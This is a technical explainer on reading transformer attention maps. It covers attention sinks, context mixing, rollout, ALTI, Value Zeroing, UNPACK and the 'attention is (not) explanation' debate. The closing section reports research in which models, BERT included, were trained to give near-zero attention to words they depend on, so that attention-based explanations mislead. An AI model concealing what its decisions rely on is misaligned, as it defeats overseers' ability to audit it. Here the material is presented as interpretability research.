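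In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a wider set of interventions on vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. They found two kinds of sink that produce similar stripes in the attention map. One kind has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length, as the idle-state explanation requires. The other has a value vector of ordinary length and broadcasts it, adding nearly the same update at many positions.

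For idle sinks, setting the value to zero or replacing it with another sink's value had little effect on the final layer, but using an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to the sink was disruptive. Blocking forces the attention the sink would have received onto other tokens, so a sink can matter even when its value vector doesn't. For broadcasting sinks, removing the sink's contribution had a clear effect, and replacing its value with an ordinary token's did more damage than using another sink's. These results come from image models, but the same tests could be applied to language models.

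A head that is nearly silent must have a short sink vector. Fesser and colleagues show that if a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention and its output is no longer than δ, then:

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

Here v_s is the sink's value vector, measured in the same space as the output, and V_max is the length of the longest value vector. If the sink gets 90% of the attention, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's vector can't be longer than about 0.17. An analyst can rule out an idle state if the sink's vector is longer than the limit.

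### Learned sink terms and output gates

If sinks exist because softmax weights must add up to 1, providing another place for spare attention should remove them from the first token. Gu and colleagues tested this in models of about 60 million parameters. In one version, each head had an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, so that attention to it wrote nothing. In another, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, a function that turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The table shows the percentage of heads that gave an average weight above 0.3 to the first token or to the extra key:

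| Type of attention | First token (%) | Extra key (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.18 | None | 3.73 |
| Softmax with extra key, value zero | 0.00 | 73.34 | 3.72 |
| Softmax with extra value only | 17.53 | None | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, weights not forced to total 1 | 0.44 | None | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights forced to total 1 | 30.24 | None | 3.74 |

(For the sigmoid without a fixed total, the percentage was calculated from rescaled weights.) The extra key took over the sink completely without making predictions worse, and the massive activations disappeared. The two sigmoid versions differ only in whether the weights must add up to 1, and only the version with that requirement had a sink. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unconstrained sigmoid reduced the share of sink heads from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the loss slightly, from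 3.07 to 3.10.

Gu and colleagues then gave the extra key a fixed nonzero value vector. When its length was 20, only 1.51% of heads used the extra key as a sink, and 25.88% used the first token again. This is good evidence that a sink needs to add little to a head's output, or at least that training favours a sink whose output the model can control.

An output gate instead multiplies the head's output by learned factors that depend on the input, so the head can attend anywhere and still write almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues proposed gating for language models in 2025. When Fesser and colleagues applied it to vision transformers, it eliminated the sinks that looked idle but increased the number that looked like broadcasters. Adding registers, which are extra tokens with no image content, moved both kinds of sink to the registers.

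These designs change how to read an attention map. If a model has an extra key that the display leaves out, the visible weights in a row add up to less than 1, and the missing weight shows how idle the head is. In a gated model, a bright cell may belong to a head whose gate is almost closed, so an analyst needs the gate's value as well as the map.

### How to read a map with a sink

A common way to make such a map readable is to delete the sink's column and rescale each row so that it adds up to 1 again. If the sink is at position 1, the new weights are:

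p_ij = a_ij / (1 − a_i1)

This makes the pattern among the other words visible, but it removes the information about how much attention they received in total. Suppose a start marker precedes "Rainy Paris streets", and two heads attend from "streets" as follows:

| Head | Start marker | Rainy | Paris | streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly idle | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Active | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

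After rescaling, both rows are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, even though the active head takes 18 times as much from the three words if the two heads have the same value vectors. It is therefore best to print 1 − a_i1 beside each rescaled row.

Deleting the first token's column also makes attention look less focused. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured this in Llama-3.1-8B with entropy, which is higher when weights are more spread out. Average entropy was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 3 tokens and 14 tokens, respectively. The heads seemed selective mainly because so much of their attention went to the first token.

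The share of attention that goes to the sink can help show whether a head is active. When the apostrophe head in Gemma attends less to the start marker, this means it has found a match. Barbero and colleagues suggest using the share to compare whole layers, and by this measure the middle layers of the Llama models were the most active. The retrieval heads described earlier similarly attended mostly to the first token when the model invented an answer.

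The share of attention on a sink is only a rough guide to whether a head is idle, because a head with 90% of its attention there may still write a long vector from the remaining 10%. The sink itself may also contribute to the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes only some sinks as "computationally active", those whose value vectors are long enough to influence the output. Comparing the length of a head's output across inputs is a more direct check.

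Spare attention may also go to tokens other than the first. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B have several sinks, and full stops or line breaks can serve as sinks in other models. An analyst who removes only the first token's column could mistake attention to a full stop for a sign that the head is retrieving information from the end of a sentence.

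## How does information reach a token by routes that one map does not show?

Attention to punctuation can also retrieve information. In some models, the comma after "John hates parties" holds information about how John feels, and later heads read it there. The later layer's map then shows high attention to a token that looks irrelevant because a comma has no emotional meaning of its own.

After the first layers, the residual stream at each position contains information that attention has brought from other positions, so a head that attends to one word's position may be reading information about another word. Each position also keeps its content from layer to layer without any attention, because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. For example, information about "Rainy" might move to the position of "Paris" in layer 2, stay there until layer 9, and then move to "streets". The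 maps for layers 3 to 8 would not show this information, and the map for layer 9 would show "streets" attending to "Paris", not to "Rainy".

### How much of a word remains at its position?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 short texts. For each position and layer, they calculated how strongly the vector there responds to a small change in each input token. They then divided the strength of each response by the total for all tokens, so the shares add up to 1.

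A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. It was still usually the largest single contributor, but some other token had a larger share at 18% of positions in layer 6 and at 30% in the last two layers.

The shares look small partly because there are so many other tokens. The texts averaged 58 tokens. At that length, if a token's own share is 30.6%, each of the other 57 tokens has on average 4% as much influence as the token itself. After the last layer, each has on average 15% as much. Most of the context came from nearby tokens, although distant ones contributed more in deep layers than in early ones.

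Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover the original word from the vector. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the token in the same text whose embedding was closest to the result. This identified the correct token for 93% of last-layer vectors. A vector can therefore hold mostly information from other positions and still identify its own word. When a heatmap column is labeled "Paris", that word can usually be recovered from the vector at that position, but the label doesn't show what else the vector holds.

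BERT represents the word differently in different layers, though. A mapping trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12.

### What does a position keep without attention?

An attention map also leaves out the residual connection, which carries each position's vector past the heads unchanged. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their earlier work on vector lengths to include it. They split the output of the attention part of a layer into a vector that came from other positions and a vector that came from the position itself. (A constant term, which they ignored, is left over.) The context-mixing ratio compares the two lengths:

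r_i = ‖context_i‖ / (‖context_i‖ + ‖own_i‖)

Here own_i includes both the residual connection and anything the heads read from position i itself. The ratio depends heavily on how much of the computation the estimate covers. These are averages on Wikipedia text:

| Basis of the estimate | BERT-base (%) | RoBERTa-base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
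| Attention weights, assuming an equal share for the residual | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weighted vectors and residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Weighted vectors, residual and rescaling | 18.8 | 16.2 |

When the whole attention block is counted, less than a fifth of a token's information in BERT-base comes from other positions, although the share for individual tokens ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. When only the attention weights are counted, nearly all of it appears to come from other positions. The overall share for the whole block was higher in models with fewer layers, at 37% in the tiny version of BERT and 15% in BERT-large.

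BERT's training may explain some of this. The model learns to fill in hidden words, and for the other words it mostly needs to reproduce what is already there. A model that predicts the next word has to turn each position's vector into a prediction of something else, so these percentages may not apply to it.

Brunner and colleagues find that a token's own share is 30.6% after one layer of BERT, while Kobayashi and colleagues find that a typical layer preserves about 81%. Much of the gap arises because the first study measures the length of each token's influence and then adds the lengths, so 57 small influences make a large total. The second adds the vectors first, which lets them partly cancel, and then measures the length of the sum. The first study's gradient also covers the MLP and any effect on the attention weights.

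Small amounts of mixing also accumulate across layers. If each of 12 layers preserved 81% of what it received, only 8% of the original content would remain at the end. This is why Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object to treating a low mixing ratio as a sign that BERT mixes little. By layer 8, the residual connection preserves the result of seven layers of mixing rather than the original word, and much of that result came from other positions.

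### Sentiment stored at punctuation

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that the information stored at a position can have little to do with the token there. They identified a direction in the residual stream that runs from negative to positive sentiment, then traced where models store and read this information.

One study gave GPT-2 small a prompt that describes a film with an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", and ends with "This movie is". Some heads at the last position attend directly to the two emotional words. Two heads in layer 7 also write sentiment into the residual stream at the last mention of "movie", and later heads read it from there.

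Pythia-2.8b relied on such intermediate positions more heavily. In a second set of prompts, one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model must predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. The relevant heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about that person, and less to the words in the phrase. The pattern remained when the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so the comma was not just receiving attention while contributing little to the heads' output.

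To find out how much the comma mattered, they swapped in value vectors from a prompt with the opposite preferences. They also froze the attention patterns, because otherwise the model could have avoided the altered commas by attending elsewhere. The outcome was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers:

| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, with their commas | −75% |
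| Only the words before the commas | −38% |
| Only the commas | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as all the words before them. The model relied more on punctuation when the answer was further away. In a test where the phrases ended in full stops, the researchers added irrelevant text after each phrase. With no added text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens and 1.15 with 22. Distance alone can't explain the change, since the added text moves the full stops and the words away from the answer by the same number of tokens.

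Tigges and colleagues then tested real film reviews that contained commas and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. Commas mattered less for the logit difference, which fell by 71% in the first case and by 18% in the second, about a quarter as much. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

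A model can gather information from several tokens at one token. Sentiment is one example, and experiments that cut attention links have found that facts about a person or place often gather at the last token of the name. A bright column at a comma in an attention map may therefore mean that the comma is a sink with a short value vector, or that it holds a summary of the preceding clause. The length of the projected value vector helps distinguish these cases, but only an intervention can show what the comma contributes.

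### Do deep layers need context in their values?

If positions hold so much information from other tokens, we might expect heads in deep layers to use it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained models in which some layers' value vectors depended only on the original token at each position. Queries and keys were still computed from the residual stream, so context could affect where a head attended but not what it read there.

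These are some of the results for a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, where a lower loss is better:

| Source of the values | Layers changed | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, as usual | None | 0.854 |
| Original token | Last 4 | 0.845 |
| Original token and residual stream | Last 4 | 0.845 |
| Original token | Every second layer | 0.849 |
| First layer's values, reused | All 12 | 0.872 |

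In the last third of the layers, values without context worked slightly better than ordinary ones, and adding the context back didn't help. Most of these versions also had a learned scaling factor, but it doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary values with the same factor had a loss of 0.858. Reusing the first layer's values in every layer, which removes context from all the values, made the model worse. A 24-layer model with 780 million parameters that looked up the values for its deep layers in a table with one entry per token beat an ordinary model on 16 of 21 benchmarks.

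In the last third of such a model, a bright cell at "Paris" does mean that the head reads only "Paris" there. In those layers, a comma would supply the same vector in every text, so the model would have to use an earlier layer to read any summary stored at the comma.

The experiment shows that a deep layer can do without information from other tokens in its values, provided that its queries and keys have access to the context. It doesn't show that the deep-layer values in ordinary models carry only the original word. The models tested were trained under the restriction from the start, so their earlier layers could adapt to it. He and colleagues also tested only two model sizes, both small by current standards.

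### Attention rollout

For ordinary models, the map of a deep layer links mixtures to mixtures. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace these links back to the input tokens. The better-known one, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. Average the attention patterns of all the heads in layer l. Call the result W_l.
2. Allow for the residual connection by mixing W_l in equal parts with the identity matrix I, a table in which every position gives all its weight to itself: A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I.
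3. Multiply the tables from the layer of interest down to the first: R_l = A_l A_{l−1} … A_1.

Each entry of R_l is one input token's share of the vector at one position. The matrix multiplication computes this share by multiplying the weights along each path that information could have taken from the token to the position, then adding the products for all the paths.

Take a two-layer model with one head per layer, reading the tokens A, B and C. The attention weights in layer 1 are:

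| Reading position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, position C gives a weight of 0 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.1 to itself. The map for layer 2 therefore shows no link from C to A.

After step 2, the layer-1 row for B becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the row for C becomes (0.25, 0.20, 0.55). The layer-2 row for C becomes (0, 0.45, 0.55). Information from A can reach C in two ways. It can move to B in layer 1 and then to C in layer 2, which gives 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. It can also move directly to C in layer 1 and stay there through layer 2, which gives 0.55 × 0.25 ≈ 0.14. Together, these routes give A a share of about 0.32 in the final vector at C, despite the zero for A in C's row of the layer-2 map.

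But this answer depends on the assumption in step 2 that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. With other residual shares, the same attention weights give very different results:

| Assumed residual share | A's share in C | B's share in C | C's own share | Part of A's share that came through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 57% |
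| 80% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 14% |

With a residual share of 90%, A contributes almost nothing, and most of what it does contribute was already at C after layer 1. The assumed share therefore affects both the estimate of how much information moved and the route it appears to have taken. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that equal shares are far off for BERT-base. Equal shares imply that 48.6% of a layer's output comes from other positions, but the measured figure is 18.8%. The error grows with depth. Over 12 layers, the residual path alone preserves 0.02% of a token's original share if each layer keeps half, and 28% if each layer keeps 90%.

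### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is its weight in A_l. An algorithm then finds the largest flow the network could carry from a position back to an input token. The narrowest link on a path limits how much it can carry, whereas in rollout every link reduces the amount.

With equal shares, the route from C to A through B has capacities of 0.45 and 0.4, so it can carry 0.4. The route through C can carry 0.25, so the total flow to A is 0.65. The flow to B is also 0.65, and the flow to C is 0.55. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, because the algorithm calculates the flow to each token separately, with the full capacities available each time. They are more even than the rollout shares of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30. Flow is better suited to picking out a group of tokens that could have mattered than to ranking them, and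 it takes much longer to compute on long texts.

To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model without a causal mask to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they compared this effect with the attention from the position that the model used for its answer. The table shows average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

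| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention did well in layer 1, where each position still holds its own token. In layer 3 it had no useful relation to importance, and rollout and flow were much better. But all three methods did poorly on a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. In the last layer, their correlations with the gradient, another measure of importance, were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

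Rollout can also overstate the first token's contribution in models that generate text. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout assigns to it stays there. Suppose every later position gives the first token 70% of its attention, roughly the average reported for Llama-3.1-8B. If rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally, then over 12 layers it assigns more than 99% of every later position's content to the first token. Yet heads that attend to a sink often copy almost nothing from it. Abnar and Zuidema warn of a bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can see, but that correction doesn't account for sinks.

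Rollout uses only attention weights, so it misses everything they leave out, including the length and direction of the vectors they multiply. On long texts, different weights could have produced the same output. Because rollout averages the heads, it also counts a path through any pair of heads, whether or not the later head can use the earlier one's output.

### ALTI

Several later methods measure the contribution of the residual connection instead of assuming it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced one called ALTI. It starts from the same breakdown that Kobayashi and colleagues used, in which the output y_i of the attention part of a layer is a sum of vectors t_ij, one from each position j. The vector from position i itself includes the residual. ALTI gives each position a score for how close its vector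 is to the output:

s_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − t_ij‖₁)

c_ij = s_ij / Σ_k s_ik

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues chose it over Euclidean length because vectors in these models have a few extremely large entries, which would dominate the result if squared.

Suppose that the vectors for position C are (4, 0) from C itself, (1, 1) from B and (−1, 0) from A. They add up to (4, 1), whose entries total 5. Their distances from this output are 1, 3 and 6. Subtracting each distance from 5 and replacing negative results with zero gives scores of 4, 2 and 0, so C's share is 0.67, B's is 0.33 and A's is zero. ALTI assigns no share to a vector that works against the output, as A's does here, even though A affected the result. Without A, the output would have been (5, 1).

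ALTI multiplies the tables of c_ij across layers, as rollout does, to get scores for the whole model. Ferrando and colleagues tested these scores by deletion. If a method identifies the important tokens, removing the top-ranked ones should sharply reduce the probability of the model's answer, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. They tried removing or keeping up to half of the tokens in three BERT-type models, on three sets of reviews and a test of verb agreement. ALTI outperformed the competing methods in every combination. The differences were small on short sentences, where important words are easy to find, and clearer on long reviews.

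### Value Zeroing

ALTI stops before the MLP, which can strengthen or erase what attention has just brought in. Mohebbi and colleagues cover the entire layer with a small intervention that they call Value Zeroing. They set the value vector of position j to zero in all of a layer's heads and recompute the layer's output at position i. Queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention pattern doesn't change. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

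C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i without j, x̃_i)

Here x̃_i is the vector at position i after the whole layer. The score is zero if removing j leaves the direction of the vector unchanged.

One test of Value Zeroing used sentences in which only one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, BERT had to choose between "do" and "does", which depends on "pictures". A good measure should show that the masked position draws on "pictures". Value Zeroing gave more weight to the decisive word than the other measures of mixing did, and raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

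A measure might agree with linguists without describing the model, so Mohebbi and colleagues made two further comparisons. In the first, they trained probes to tell from the vector at the hidden word whether that word should be singular or plural. They then checked whether the probes did better in the layers where a measure gave more weight to the decisive word. In the second, they blanked out input tokens one at a time and compared the effects on BERT's answer with each measure's scores, which they combined across layers as in rollout. These are the rank correlations for BERT without further training:

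| Measure | With success of probes | With effect of blanking out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Length of weighted vector | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Length, with residual and rescaling | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

(In the first column, ALTI's scores are for single layers, without the multiplication.) Value Zeroing did best in both comparisons, but the first uses only 12 layers, so chance could easily produce the gap between 0.65 and 0.52. The second uses many more data points, but even the best correlation there is low, and it rose only to 0.31 after the researchers trained BERT on the task. So Value Zeroing is the best of these measures at estimating which words BERT's answer depends on, but it is a poor substitute for removing the words and seeing how the answer changes.

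Including the residual made the length measure worse in both tests, even though the residual is part of the computation. Value Zeroing avoids this problem by leaving the residual intact and measuring only what the other positions add to it. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) later applied the method to speech models.

### Information flow routes

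A table of shares shows how much of each input token reaches a position but not the path it took. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extract the paths themselves. They treat the vectors at each position and layer as points in a network, joined by attention heads, MLPs and residual connections. The procedure works backwards from a prediction:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position.
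2. Break this vector into the parts that formed it, and calculate the importance of each part with ALTI's formula for c_ij.
3. Keep the links whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03, and drop the others.
4. Repeat for every vector at the other end of a link that was kept, until the links reach the input.

Ferrando and Voita tested their method on GPT-2 small with sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Other researchers had already used activation patching to identify the heads involved. The routes contained most of these heads, along with several that appeared in nearly every prediction. Many of the extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. This suggests that the extra heads do general processing used for any such sentence.

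The method took 5 seconds for 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated version of patching. It also doesn't need a matching pair of prompts, so it works on ordinary text. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita found that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the fragments of a word were important across many kinds of text. Other components were active mainly on code or on text in particular languages.

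The threshold applies to one link at a time. A chain of five links, each with an importance of 0.05, would pass a threshold of 0.03, even though the product of their importances is less than one in a million. A link in the final graph is therefore important to the vector it feeds into, but not necessarily to the prediction.

### Routes through queries and keys

Rollout, flow, ALTI, Value Zeroing and information flow routes have a blind spot in common. They take the attention patterns as given and follow only the content that heads move. But an earlier head can also affect a later one by changing where it attends. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for one head to build on another, which they call composition:

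- In V-composition, the later head reads what the earlier head wrote and moves it on. This is how "Rainy" could reach "streets" through "Paris".
- In K-composition, which induction heads depend on, the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys.
- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and so what it looks for. The heads that tracked swapped boxes in Gemma2-9B worked this way.

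Multiplying attention weights makes some sense for V-composition. If one head puts 0.8 of B's attention on A, and a later head puts 0.9 of C's attention on B, the two heads link C to A with a weight of 0.72. No such product describes K- and Q-composition, where the earlier head might write a single signal that moves the later head's attention from one end of the text to the other. The later head need not copy that signal, so rollout would not attribute the change to the signal's source.

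Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, developed an attribution method called UNPACK that also follows queries and keys. It relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the stream at a source position consists of parts c_1, c_2 and so on, each written by a different component, then the attention score is also a sum (leaving out the scaling factor):

s = Σ_k q · (c_k W_K)

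UNPACK starts with the logit of the predicted word and divides the credit among the model's components according to how much each one raised or lowered it. It then divides each attention head's credit among the source positions, and then among the earlier components that formed the head's queries, keys and values. It repeats this until all the credit has reached the input tokens. Unlike ALTI's shares, the credit can be negative, so UNPACK can represent suppression.

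On 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, the versions that followed all three inputs gave "Mary" more credit than the first "John" 99% of the time. The versions that followed only keys did so 55 to 78% of the time, so keys alone are not enough. But Chen and colleagues didn't include a version that followed only values, so we can't tell from this comparison how much queries and keys add to the earlier methods.

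A second test is more informative about the mechanism. The model has to avoid repeating "John", and the second mention shows that the name is a repeat. When Chen and colleagues traced the credit for predicting "John", the first mention received 22.2 on their scale and the second only 7.3. In sentences with three different names, a name at the second position received 23.9 for predicting itself and 8.7 for predicting an unrelated name. The second "John" got about as little credit as an unrelated name, although simple copying would have given it more.

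The researchers also checked three connections between groups of heads that earlier patching experiments had established, one for each kind of composition. UNPACK found the expected earlier heads at least 95% of the time. But the rankings were this clear only when the researchers looked at the right kind of composition, which they knew in advance. Without that filter, MLPs and early heads got high scores because so many paths ran through them.

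The number of paths makes them hard to list. In each layer of GPT-2 small, information has 13 options: it can pass through one of 12 heads or stay on the residual connection. Over 12 layers, that gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion combinations, before counting MLPs, intermediate positions or the three kinds of composition. Each extra layer multiplies the total by 13. Rollout can add up all its paths with a few matrix multiplications, but only because it treats every link as a plain weight.

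UNPACK limits the number of paths by dropping any whose credit falls below a threshold and storing at most 2,000 for each component it examines. This works well if a few strong paths carry most of the effect. If the effect is spread over thousands of weak paths, the method may miss them, and Chen and colleagues expect this risk to be greater in deeper models. UNPACK also divides credit equally among queries, keys and values. Like rollout's equal shares, this split is an assumption.

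## Can different attention patterns give the same output?

UNPACK and similar methods start from the attention pattern that the model produced. But if a head could have spread its weights quite differently without changing the model's answer, a high weight does little to explain that answer. Researchers argued about this in 2019, mostly using text classifiers much simpler than today's language models.

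Much of the argument depends on what counts as a good explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a negative film review is plausible even if the word had no effect on the model's output.

### Changing the weights of a trained model

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They argued that if the attention weights faithfully explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

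For the first test, they used the gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word) and leave-one-out (how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These are some of the averages. The last column comes from a simpler model in which each word's vector is independent of the other words:

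| Task and class | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simpler model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.37 means the two measures put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give half. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance, and they accept that many irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than with attention on almost every dataset. Noise also wouldn't explain why attention agrees with them so much better in the simpler model.

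For the second test, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. Shuffling typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Those predictions probably depend on a few words, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

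The BiLSTM is a likely reason for these results. It may add information from the whole review to each word's vector, including the one at "was", before the attention layer averages them. If most of the vectors already encode the review's sentiment, almost any weighted average of them will too.

### How many items must go before the decision changes?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the easier question of whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes.

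Some of their models used a final attention layer over sentences, usually ten or fewer. In 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing the sentence with the most attention nor removing a random other sentence changed the decision. When only one of the two removals changed it, it was usually that of the top sentence. On the question topics, for example, the decision changed only for the top sentence in 8.7% of texts and only for the random sentence in 1.3%.

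If a model's decision stays the same after one item is removed, that isn't evidence against the attention weights, because the text may contain several sentences that would each be enough for that decision. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one by one, in different orders. If an order ranks items well by importance, the decision should change after few removals. Ranking by attention usually worked better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient for each attention weight worked better still. For every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the number of texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did.

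The encoder made a large difference here too. In models with a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same until most of the items had been removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Do altered weights amount to another explanation?

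Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had not found an alternative model. A trained model computes its weights from the text, and its other parts learned to work with those weights. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text. A two-class classifier gave them a lot of freedom because its prediction depends on one number. An average film review in their data had 179 words, and so 179 weights. The weights must reproduce that number and add up to 1, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them without affecting the prediction.

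Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they set all attention weights to equal values and retrained the model. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 when classifying news as business or world, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes notes. They dropped the news dataset and another like it because attention can't explain much where the model hardly needs it.

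The second test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from random initialization alone. The weights varied widely for notes without diabetes, so finding very different weights there is less surprising. They were fairly stable for short film reviews.

For the third test, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. The fourth passes a model's weights to a small classifier that sees each word separately, to check whether the weights pick out informative words. The table shows the small classifier's F1 scores:

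| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small classifier did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four tasks.

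But the adversary also supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. On long film reviews, the version in the table performed the task as well as the original model, scoring 0.905. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.693. So a complete model can predict equally well with very different attention. Those weights were probably useless to the small classifier because it processes only the word at each position, whereas the adversary's BiLSTM could move information to the positions that received attention.

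### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to words that they needed. If m is the total attention on a list of such words, they added this penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − m)

The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as m approaches 1. The number λ sets its strength.

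They applied this to BERT as well as to recurrent models. For BERT, they penalized attention from the [CLS] token, whose final vector gives the prediction. They also stopped the listed words and the other words from attending to each other. These are results for the version that penalized the average over heads:

| Task | Listed words | Accuracy without the words (%) | Accuracy, ordinary → penalized (%) | Attention to the words, ordinary → penalized (%) |
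|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 13.9 → 0.01 |
| Gender of a person | Gender words | 72.8 | 100 → 99.9 | 80.8 → under 0.001 |
| Sentiment, with an unrelated sentence added | The review | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.9 | 59.0 → under 0.01 |

The sentiment task is the clearest case because a model can only guess without the review, so one that scores 90.9% must be using it. On the occupation task, by contrast, the gender words add only about two points of accuracy. Penalizing the head with the most attention instead of the average across heads gave similar results, so checking heads one by one wouldn't have shown what the model was using.

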